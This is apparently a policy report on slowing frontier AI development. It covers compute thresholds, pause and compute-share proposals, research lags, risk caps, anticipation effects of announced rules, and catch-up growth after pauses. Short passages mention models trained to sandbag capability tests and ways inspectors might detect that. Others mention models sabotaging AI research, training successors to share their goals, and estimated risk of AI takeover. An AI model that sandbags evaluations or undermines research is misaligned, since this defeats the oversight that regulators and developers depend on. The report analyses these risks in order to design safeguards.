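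More models are also crossing the threshold. About 20 were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The visible political response has been to argue over where to set the threshold. In 2025 the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission had still not committed to updating it by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary models and too loose for dangerous ones at the same time.

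Each proposed fix adds something else to define. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The EU's 2025 draft guidance treated a fine-tuned model as new only if fine-tuning used more than a third of that compute, according to *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, so a developer could add 30 percent and still call the result a version of the old model. Both rules would miss most fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from using much more compute at inference.

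### A pause with all compute serving customers

The four options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 avoid this loophole. They restrict how companies use their compute and models, whatever the size of a training run, so they also cover inference for internal research.

The simplest option is the pause, under which companies may use their compute only to run inference for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. They keep their revenue and gain from serving customers more cheaply, so their engineers would keep making inference more efficient. The AI Futures Project regards this as one of the two biggest weaknesses of the pause, since more efficient inference also makes AI research more efficient once the pause ends.

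The other weakness is stored training data. A company could save the records of its models' work for customers and train on them later. It could also sell model access to a friendly outside firm, which would have the model attempt thousands of tasks, grade the results and sell them back. The outside firm would formally be a customer, but the company would get much of what it needs for its next training run. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or other records of external use.

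An inspector has to check that the customers are real and that the outputs aren't reused as training data. Employee interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if penalties were harsh enough, but the AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Detecting a frontier training run should be much easier than detecting stored data, because any such run during a pause breaks the rule.

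A pause stops frontier training at whatever level companies have reached, so when it slows progress most depends on when the government orders it. The group's members are confident that strict limits make sense from about the time AI fully automates software engineering, but they disagree about whether to impose them now. They also believe that the US government could order a pause with almost no preparation. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. If the reader is right, a pause might still have to wait for Congress, even though it is the quickest option to design.

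### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

The second option lets some research continue. Each company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25 percent to independent safety organisations. At most 5 percent remains for capability research. The customer minimum is necessary because, in Gan's model, labs that face only a safety minimum can meet it with compute taken from customers and carry on racing.

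A company gains from this arrangement if it can find more paying customers or produce safety work that helps its own products. It can defeat the purpose by labelling capability research as safety research. The two overlap. For instance, a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. The company also knows far more about its own experiments than any official does. The AI Futures Project assumes that even honestly labelled safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research.

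Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff gives a rough idea of how much the labels matter. A lab that keeps capability research to 5 percent takes about 33 months instead of 18, or about 28 with the assumed spillover from safety work, equivalent to 10 percent. If the lab secretly used all the safety compute for capability research, its true share would be 30 percent and it would finish in about 21 months. The rule would then have delayed the lab by about three months instead of ten.

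### Publication as a way to enforce the safety share

Requiring publication is meant to make the "safety" label less important. A company that has to publish whatever it does with its safety compute can still use it for capability research, but it pays for all the compute and its competitors get the results free. Auditors then need to check that the company has published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

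If companies had to publish everything, researchers might avoid testing their company's best code and algorithms, because competitors would see them, and study older, less important systems instead. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish all results and most code, with exceptions approved in advance for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors, who could see the full records, would make sure that any capability advance was published. The minimum would start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability research. It would rise to 25 percent only once the arrangement was producing safety advances without too much capability progress.

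*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the same group's scenario for a US-Chinese agreement, makes a broader case for publication. Its example is research into models that reason in a form humans cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore such models in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival at once and would have to share any advantage it gained itself. If the research were visible only to auditors, the company would again have a reason to try, and it would also want to persuade the government that the method was safe.

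Public records also allow many more people to look for violations. According to the plan, a company could outwit a few overstretched auditors more easily than it could predict what the whole public might notice. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member whose job is to develop third-party auditing similarly calls auditing more limited and less flexible than transparency.

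But publication could discourage some of the safety research that matters most. A company that had to publish every test might avoid looking for misbehaviour in its own models, a risk that the *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls "safety theater". Publishing also helps foreign competitors. The plan estimates, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent if researchers could come and go but reports leaving the research sites were partly redacted, and 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside. For a purely American measure, the AI Futures Project therefore asks companies to publish only their safety research. The 5 percent for capability research would stay secret, so the race would continue there on a smaller scale.

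The group considers one alternative competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. This would protect commercial secrets, but it would bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

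### Measuring capability and hiding it

Progress can speed up even if the shares stay fixed, because total compute grows and research methods improve. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and change the shares if progress is too fast. It suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests so that companies cannot prepare for them.

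Companies would then have a reason to train their models to underperform on tests of AI research, or "sandbag", so that they could keep their existing allowance. The group thinks inspectors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, or by using AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Inspectors would therefore need access to the model and its development records, not just its test scores.

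Another defect of fixed shares is that they add most of the delay at relatively low capability levels. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a rule that doubled the length of every step would add 15 months to the first half of the capability range and only three to the second, where most of the danger lies. Time is also more valuable late in the takeoff because more capable models can help with safety research. A government could tighten the shares as capabilities rise, but this would depend on the same measurements that companies have a reason to distort.

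### A nine-month lag on models used for AI research

The third option would let companies use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait would be compulsory and much longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November.

The lag weakens a feedback loop in which each new model helps to build a better one, and it has more effect when progress is faster. With a nine-month lag, the permitted model would be one doubling behind the newest if research ability doubled every nine months, and nine doublings behind if it doubled every month. Compared with minimum compute shares, the lag therefore allows faster progress at low capability levels and slows it more at high ones. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win support from people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, because if they are right, the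 rule will barely slow progress.

Companies would also have more reason to release a new model to customers, since they couldn't yet use it in their own laboratories. The public would then often have access to a model before the company used it to build the next one. The lag before internal use would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. But another reader of the AI Futures Project's post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

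The same reader pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. A company could declare a model finished, start the nine-month clock and keep improving the model with small updates or better software tools. It could also give an old model far more inference compute per task. The savings estimated by Pistillo and Villalobos suggest this could recover part of the lost ability, at least until the techniques plateaued. A workable rule would probably need to restart the clock after any substantial update and count the old model's inference compute.

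Inspectors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Some cases are clear, such as a model designing a training run. A model fixing the company's general software is harder to classify, because that work also speeds up the company's researchers. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but each would give companies another way to mislabel restricted work. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. It thinks inspectors could learn with practice to distinguish AI research from other work.

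A variant would cap the capability of models used for research instead of their age. This avoids having to determine when training ended but gives companies a direct reason to understate what their models can do. The group thinks one country acting alone could sustain a cap that never rose only if it were fairly high.

IFP's version of pacing moves resources out of the most dangerous kinds of automated research once they pass a threshold. It requires a similar classification but would restrict less. IFP hopes people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such conditional rules. A company could evade the rules by spreading a restricted activity across several projects that each looked harmless.

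### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project ultimately prefers the fourth option, which limits the danger more directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk each company would create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because regulators can't learn from an accident that nobody survives.

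The figure of 1 percent a month comes from the group's worked example. In it, the assessors put the risk of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff and around 40 percent under this regime with the United States still ahead of China, then the example divides that 40 percent among three companies. The group chose these numbers for illustration and is highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. At exactly 1 percent a month each, three companies would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months, so keeping the total that low also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The group itself calls 1 percent a month enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

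A company could meet this cap without slowing down by making its work safer. It might choose a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw a model that tried to influence the training of its successor. None of these steps would help it meet a compute limit. The risk cap should also slow progress most when danger is greatest, probably late in the takeoff, and let progress continue when a company can make a strong case for safety. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is most interested in this option too, though it is harder to implement. He also likes a minimum share for safety research but sees obvious problems in defining what would count.

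The assessors are the weak point. They need to know how a company uses its models for research, what incidents it has had, whether it trained its models to appear safer than they are, and who can shut a model down. Even with this information, two honest experts could give very different estimates. Companies would therefore try to influence the assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also fears that companies would focus on lowering next month's estimate and neglect alignment research that might take years to produce results.

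Access is another problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post noted that METR's access to Anthropic, the only demonstrated example of employee-level access, is voluntary and that the company can withdraw it. Another contrasted this with banking, where banks cannot legally refuse examiners access. Without similar powers, assessors could lose access just as their findings were about to constrain a company. METR's existing risk report also contains no quantitative estimates, so the method on which the cap depends still has to be developed.

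A government could also abuse the system by pressing assessors to give a company it disliked a high estimate, or a favoured company a low one, and nobody could easily prove bias. Compute shares are less vulnerable because they apply equally to every company. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the violation would show more clearly in the compute records. IFP makes a low risk of misuse one of its five tests for any policy in this area. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that full publication would also help, because courts and the public could then judge whether a regulator was punishing a company unfairly.

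These objections are a strong reason not to begin with the risk cap, though they don't rule it out. The AI Futures Project worked out its proposals in about a week and presents them as tentative. It recommends piloting all of them, especially a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, and warns that a badly run risk cap could displace rules that are harder to game.

### Comparing the four options

An interim measure also has to be replaceable. The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, move to either the compute shares or the lag, and finish with the risk cap. A government can end a pause by order, but companies would come out of it with stored data and more efficient systems. The government can change the shares or shorten the lag in small steps. The lag also gives auditors practice in recognising when AI is doing AI research, a skill they would need under the risk cap. No government has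 tried any of the four options, so the ratings below are judgements about their design.

| Option | Exposure to gaming | Ease of checking | Ease of later replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | Moderate: companies can store training data and use friendly firms as customers | High for large training runs, lower for stored data | Easy to end by order, but stored data and efficiency gains could cause a sudden jump |
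| 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | Moderate with publication, high without it | Moderate: auditors must trace compute and check publication | High: officials can adjust the shares gradually and keep the auditors |
| Nine-month lag on models used for AI research | Moderate to high: companies can dispute when training ended or relabel research | Moderate to low: auditors must classify what models are doing | High: officials can shorten the lag gradually, and auditors gain skills for the risk cap |
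| Cap on assessed risk, such as 1 percent a month | High if companies or governments can influence assessors | Low: the estimates depend on expert judgement | Intended as the lasting regime; officials can change the limit, but a poor version could displace better rules |

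## Handling the time between announcement and start

A government can rarely enforce a new limit on the day it announces one. Until it does, companies know roughly what is coming and are free to act on it. An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour that a rule causes before it is in force. A frontier developer that expects a limit on training can start its next large run early, release a model before the cut-off date, buy chips while the sale is still legal, or lobby over the cut-off and the exemptions. It can also hold back investment in a data centre that the rule might leave idle.

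An announced rule can speed up one activity and slow down another, because companies hurry to get what will keep its value under the rule and put off buying what won't. If a limit on large training runs starts in a year, a company has a strong reason to train before then on the chips it already owns, but less reason to order chips that will arrive in 18 months. An upcoming ban on chip sales speeds up orders instead, because buyers can keep using the chips after the ban starts.

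Giving notice is most dangerous late in a takeoff. If, halfway through Gan's full-speed takeoff, a government gave three months' notice of a pause, the labs could finish the takeoff before the pause began.

### When rushing pays

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the first section, plans to release a model on August 1. The government announces that any model released from July 1 onward must meet new testing and security requirements, which would cost Alder $40 million. Models released before July 1 get a permanent legacy exemption, so they never have to meet the new requirements.

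Alder could release the model three months early, on May 1. This would cost $29 million: $12 million in overtime and extra compute, $10 million in sales lost because the product is less finished, and $7 million in repairs after release. Rushing would still leave Alder $11 million better off. The calculation leaves out any harm that a less tested model does to the public.

Now suppose the exemption lasts only a year. Alder still has to pay the $40 million, but a year later. At 10 percent interest, it needs to set aside $40 million/1.1 = $36.4 million today, so the exemption saves it about $3.6 million. That is far less than the $29 million cost of rushing, so Alder keeps its August date. An exemption of n years is worth 40 × (1 − 1.1^−n) million dollars, so it would have to last about 13.5 years to cover the cost of rushing.

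This result depends on the model still being on sale when the exemption ends. If Alder intends to replace it after ten months, a one-year exemption saves the full $40 million and makes rushing profitable again. Frontier developers often replace their models within a year, so an exemption that would be short for a factory could be permanent in practice for an AI model.

Doubt about the rule also reduces rushing. If Alder thinks the rule has a probability q of taking effect, the permanent exemption is worth 40q, and rushing is worthwhile only when q is above 29/40, or 72.5 percent. A rule that everyone expects to take effect therefore causes the most rushing, but also the most preparation.

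### The case against protecting existing investments

Legal scholars use the term "transition relief" for exemptions, delays, compensation and other ways of softening a change in the law. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that governments usually do better not to offer it. In his view, a change in the law resembles other business risks, which governments mostly leave to the market.

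Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the reasoning with floods. If people expect the government to cover half their flood losses, they build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects to be exempt from a ban if its product proves harmful will make too much of it. A manufacturer that expects no exemption takes the chance of a ban into account from the start. It can spread the remaining risk through insurance or, if it is a large company, among its many shareholders. By this argument, an AI developer that expects no exemption has a reason to build its current models so that they could meet future law.

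Kaplow's conclusion assumes that the new law is good and that companies know in advance how the government will treat existing investments. These assumptions may not hold for AI. If the law is harmful, delay and exemptions reduce the damage. Kaplow leaves aside the case where a major reform is under discussion and nobody knows what relief it will include, which is roughly the position of frontier developers in the United States.

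He also ranks the forms of relief by harm, assuming they are equally generous to existing producers. Compensation does the least harm because the government pays producers and the dangerous activity stops. An exemption is worse because it lets existing producers carry on. A delay is worse still because new producers can also enter before the start date, and may hurry to do so.

Starting immediately with a weaker rule is often better than delaying the full one. Suppose the net benefit of a rule with strictness s is 2s − s², which is highest at s = 1. At 90 percent strictness, the rule gives 99 percent of the maximum benefit, while a delay that spares companies the same burden gives about 90 percent. At 20 percent strictness, the rule gives 36 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the equivalent delay. The curve is only an illustration, but the advantage exists whenever the first steps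 do more good than the last ones. This supports the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low safety minimum and raise it later.

Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* gives a reason to allow some exemptions. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to satisfy the rules of the time, and a better scrubber is now available. Replacing the old one costs the full price of a new one, but the public benefits only from the extra smoke removed. Letting the factory keep its old scrubber may therefore be better for society, even if new factories have to install the better kind.

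Shavell's argument supports exemptions for developers that have already complied with a standard. A developer that has paid for outside testing and strong security has a good case for keeping them when the standard changes slightly, but one that released a model with few safeguards just before the cut-off does not. An exemption based on this reasoning would therefore depend on the safeguards a model already has, whereas most legacy exemptions depend only on its date.

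### Evidence from climate policy

Economists have studied anticipation effects most closely in energy markets. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues trace the "green paradox" to work by Sinclair in 1992 and Sinn in 2008. If fossil fuel owners expect a climate policy to reduce their future profits, they sell more now. Prices fall, consumption rises, and the policy increases emissions before it begins.

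Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never enacted. They compared daily changes in a prediction market's odds that the bill would pass with changes in oil futures prices, and found that prices fell when the odds rose. From these measured price changes, they predict that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent.

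The results were weaker for a law that did pass. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) studied the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. In theory, coal owners, especially those with high-sulphur coal, should have sold more before the limits began. The researchers found strong evidence that coal prices fell and some indication that plants burned more coal, but no evidence that plants switched to dirtier coal. They conclude that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

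Investment can move in the opposite direction. Climate policies reduced publicly traded oil and gas companies' investment by an estimated 6.5 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2019, with the largest effect in Europe. A new oil field takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expects demand to fall has a reason not to develop it. Schneider (2023) reviews the conflicting results and concludes that anticipation effects are too large for planners to ignore, but that researchers tend to overestimate how much these effects influence climate targets.

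The original theory concerns a limited stock of fuel that owners can sell now or later, and AI capability is not a limited stock. But Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2010), in *Announcing Climate Policy*, show that the effect doesn't require scarcity. In their model, announcing a carbon tax early raises emissions before the tax starts because households change how much they save and consume. This happens even when fuel is plentiful and even when households doubt that the government will go through with the tax.

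Anticipation may also be more serious for AI. A company that sells a barrel of oil early cannot sell it again later, so some of the early emissions are only moved forward in time. But a model trained early still exists after the limit begins, and the company may be able to use it to build the next one. The climate evidence is therefore a good reason to expect some response, but a poor guide to how large it will be.

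### Buying chips before export controls

Chinese technology companies have bought chips ahead of US export controls, much as states may build weapons before an arms freeze. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with $1 billion due for delivery that year and the rest in 2024. Fear of new controls was one reason. On October 17 the US government announced tighter controls that would take effect after 30 days. Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirements for its main data-centre chips applied immediately, according to a securities filing by the company.

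The companies reportedly placed the orders in response to the threat of controls, but it is unclear how many chips they would have bought anyway, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT. Nvidia also could not make all the chips at once, so a buyer that wanted to stockpile had to wait, and the government could stop shipments before the order was complete. Stockpiling is therefore a bigger problem for goods that sellers can supply from stock than for those with a long waiting list.

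### The EU postponement

The EU AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. According to the European Commission, most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the final text appeared on July 24, 2026, nine days before the first deadline. In the eight months between the proposal and the final text, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a date that would probably change.

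The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start back 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delays to technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems not being ready on time. Companies that wanted to comply early would have had to guess at some of the details.

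The regulation also changes who has to comply. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly later, so postponing the duties also moved the exemption's cut-off. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to meet the duties from its first day under the original date, but it can now stay on sale indefinitely without meeting them. Among exempt systems, only those meant for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, August 2, 2030.

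Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the start date can keep selling further units of the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to make one early sale and then leave the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the system safer.

Other EU rules are much stricter. Generative AI systems already on the market by August 2, 2026 got only four more months to start marking their output as artificial. A new ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026 and covers both old and new systems. Under the original Act, general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, have until August 2, 2027 to comply if they were on the market before August 2, 2025.

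The text shows what companies stand to gain by selling early, but it doesn't show how many will do so. If they respond as Alder did, an unusually large number of high-risk systems should go on sale in the months before December 2027.

### China's registration duty

China has tried to keep track of exports while it prepares its controls. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26. The public had until November 15 to comment.

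Registration began on the day of the announcement and continues until the final list applies. A company has to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. It must report the buyer, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. MOFCOM also requires companies to register exports that have begun but are not complete, so a company can't avoid registering by signing a contract early.

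In an interview published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said its reasons were to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against possible risks. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must register but don't need approval, so a company can still rush a sale before the controls begin, though the ministry will know about it. The records could also provide a dated list of transactions between announcement and start, which most research on anticipation lacks.

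The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so a company could in principle avoid the controls by publishing a listed method now. Companies have little reason to do this for restricted technologies, because CCTV News quotes the ministry as planning nearly automatic licences for open-source AI. The incentive may be stronger for prohibited technologies, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, because no export licence would be available later, but publication is also the most dangerous response for these technologies.

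### Removing the reason to rush

The simplest remedy is to give no notice. This works for orders to stop doing something, because a company can halt a training run the same day, which is one advantage of the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes. New duties usually need notice, because nobody can set up a testing programme overnight, and a government that demands one immediately will have to grant exceptions or postpone the requirement.

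A government can instead back-date the cut-off and still allow time to comply. Suppose it announces on March 1 that its requirements will cover every model released after that day, but that companies have until September to meet them. Alder then gains nothing by moving its release from August to May. It also can't fairly complain of being surprised, because it knew about the requirements when it chose its release date. But the announcement is not yet law, and if the legislature takes two years or changes the terms, companies spend that time preparing for a rule that may never take effect.

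Applying a rule to the period before its announcement is harder to justify. Kaplow argues that it can be right when a product was always harmful but officials didn't know. The prospect of a backdated penalty then gives the manufacturer a reason to look for hazards itself. Backdating is wrong when the product became harmful only because circumstances changed. The first case includes a model that could already break into computer systems when its developer released it, and the second includes one that became dangerous because other people later built better tools around it. Officials would often struggle to tell the two apart.

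The US Constitution also prohibits retroactive criminal laws and laws that punish named people without a trial, and it requires compensation when the government takes property. Kaplow thinks such limits may exist to stop governments from singling out opponents. That is a real danger in AI, where there are so few frontier developers that a carefully chosen past date could affect just one of them. Companies surprised by a backdated rule may also not believe the government's next promise.

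Companies often defend exemptions by saying they relied on the old law. Kaplow considers this circular, because a company that knows governments don't grant exemptions can't reasonably rely on getting one. Kaplow's objection is convincing for large developers, whose chief executives have asked for legal limits. It is less convincing for a small firm without lawyers, and Kaplow accepts that some people misjudge risks and may need protection.

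An exemption can also give established companies more than they would have lost. If a law bans new manufacturers of a product but exempts existing ones, it protects the existing ones from new competitors. In the earlier example, a permanent exemption would give Alder a $40 million advantage over a competitor that enters after the cut-off. A one-year exemption would reduce the advantage to $3.6 million if Alder's model stays on sale, and would be less worth lobbying for. Kaplow warns that exemptions can win over opponents of bad laws as well as good ones, and that they tend to go to companies with political influence.

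Registration works best together with a back-dated cut-off. If developers had to report their chips, current training runs and unreleased models on the day of the announcement, inspectors could later check which ones existed at the cut-off. For a limit on frontier training, combining both with a grace period of a few months looks better than setting a distant start date with a permanent exemption. It treats new and established companies more equally and gives developers much less to gain by rushing. But the government would need legal power to demand the reports before the main law has passed.

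### When the start date keeps moving

A postponement helps companies that waited and leaves those that complied early with costs their competitors have avoided. Suppose Birch, Alder's competitor, plans to launch a product just after a new law is due to start. Preparing on time costs $40 million. If the law starts on time and Birch hasn't prepared, it still pays the $40 million and also loses $20 million in sales because its launch is late.

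If a 16-month postponement only defers the cost, Birch saves about $4.8 million in interest by waiting, and it should prepare unless the chance of postponement is above 81 percent. But if the postponement also moves the cut-off for a permanent exemption, as happened in the EU, Birch can launch before the new date and never pay. Waiting could then save the whole $40 million, and Birch should prepare only if the chance of postponement is below 33 percent.

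One postponement might not raise p that far, but several could. Kaplow points out that if a government keeps breaking its promises, people eventually ignore them. The companies that took the first deadline seriously then have the most reason to ignore the next one. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, even in fields with a longer record. US climate policy has changed direction with almost every administration since 2009, yet Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues (2026) present *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* as the first comprehensive study of how uncertainty about that policy affects the economy.

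A government that has to postpone a rule can still protect companies that complied early by keeping the exemption's original cut-off date. The EU could have delayed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and exempted only systems on sale before August 2, 2026. Companies would have had the same 16 months to wait for the missing standards, but a product launched during the delay would have had to comply at the end of it.

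## Setting the length and the way out

How a measure will end affects what companies do from its first day. Suppose a year-long pause on capability research costs Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, $100 million a month in profit. Alder can use the year to prepare for the restart by ordering chips, storing data and working out ideas to test later. It can wait, serving its customers and spending as little as possible. Or it can invest in safety research.

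Suppose a $150 million safety programme would show within nine months that Alder's next model was safe to train. If the pause ends on a fixed date, the programme doesn't shorten it, so the pause gives Alder no reason to pay for the programme. If officials can release a company early on good evidence, the same programme saves Alder three months of lost profit, or $300 million. A fixed date instead gives Alder more reason to prepare for the restart, because it knows exactly when its new chips will become useful.

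This built-up potential is called an overhang, and the unusually fast progress it can allow after a restriction ends is called catch-up growth. Many critics of pauses argue that catch-up growth would cancel the benefit of a pause, or even leave the world in more danger than if nobody had paused.

### The overhang argument, premise by premise

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, separates the assumptions behind this argument. All of them have to be roughly true for a pause to backfire.

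The inputs to AI keep improving while AI development is paused. Chips, for example, get faster and cheaper, so a company can afford a much larger training run after the pause than before it. But AI developers are among the chip industry's main customers, so a pause might reduce the demand that funds better chips.

The argument also assumes that companies can turn those inputs into capability quickly. AI Impacts compares two simple cases. If companies only resume their old rate of progress, a one-year pause leaves them permanently a year behind where they would have been. If they regain their old path, they soon have models as capable as if they had never stopped. AI Impacts expects the real outcome to fall between these cases but doesn't know where. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, so skipping a step makes the next run less effective. They also lose the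 revenue, investment, staff and research tools that better models would have brought them. A company that pauses alone keeps most of its lead if it can regain its old path, but loses a month of lead for every month of pause if it can only resume its old rate.

Companies can make a sudden jump only if the limit ends suddenly or they find a way around it. A limit can end suddenly if it expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a foreign rival's progress. If officials lift the limit in small steps, companies have no sudden jump to make.

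Finally, late and fast progress has to be worse than steady progress, and there are good reasons to believe it is. Rushing through the last stages wastes the months in which safety research is most productive and gives governments and the public less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

### The search for past cases

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases in which an outside event stopped progress in a technology while its inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. It found one partial example in several hundred graphs, which came from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

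That example is the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, and significant progress did not resume until 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the pre-war trend. Few people were spending money on fast cars, so the delay may have lasted longer than it would in an important industry.

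Optical fibre performance stalled for a technical reason, because engineers needed three design changes to work at the same time. It looks like a better example on a graph only because performance then returned to trend. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the cost of making alcohol suddenly fell.

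AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of cases. Temporary bans rarely end on time, because the coalition that won the ban still exists and now defends the status quo, while the industry has less money to fight it. Governments also tend to replace a ban with milder restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which are still in force. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, students and researchers.

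Critics reply that governments have rarely paused an important technology, so the lack of overhangs may only reflect the lack of pauses. Some point to the US Navy, which built few large warships under the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and then built aircraft carriers rapidly in the 1940s. But the United States was at war by then and would have built many ships anyway.

The search is good evidence against treating catch-up growth as the normal result of a pause, but weaker evidence about the pauses now under discussion. Under the AI Futures Project's pause, companies would keep their revenue, so they could still employ researchers and buy chips. There is therefore much less reason to expect the inputs to stop improving.

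### How growing compute changes the restart

Gan (2026) also estimates catch-up growth in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using the same 18-month takeoff as in his racing model. Suppose a lab pauses for the first 12 months, while its compute quadruples. If it then returns to its usual 50 percent research share, its research starts at twice the usual speed, because speed rises with the square root of compute.

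The lab finishes the takeoff about 11 months after the restart instead of 18. It is 5.2 months late, so it has made up nearly seven of the 12 months, a result between AI Impacts' two simple cases. By the same formulas, it crosses the second half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

But the lab doesn't have to use its extra compute for capability research. Gan's replay identity gives the research share that would take it along its old path at the old speed:

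x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ and K are the usual research share and total compute, G is the growth rate of compute (about 0.116 per month), τ is the length of the pause, and u is months since the restart. The left-hand side is the late lab's research compute at u, and the right-hand side is the research compute of a lab that never paused, u months into the takeoff. For a 12-month pause, e^(−Gτ) is one quarter, so the late lab needs a quarter of the usual 50 percent. It can follow the full-speed path exactly a year late with one eighth of its compute, which leaves seven eighths for safety research or customers.

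This suggests a way to prevent catch-up growth. When a pause ends, the government can cap the research share at the level that reproduces the old pace: 25 percent after six months, 12.5 percent after a year and about 3 percent after two years. The government would have to keep inspecting companies after the pause. The cap might also have to be even lower, because Gan's identity includes only compute, and researchers who spent the pause planning better algorithms would get more out of every chip.

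The growth in compute that worries opponents of a pause therefore also means that companies would give up little by restarting slowly. If AI Impacts is right that a pause would hold back the chip industry, companies would have less growth to catch up with, but also less compute to spare for safety.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan uses the identity to test whether a government can make two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which he sets at 4.92 percent for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

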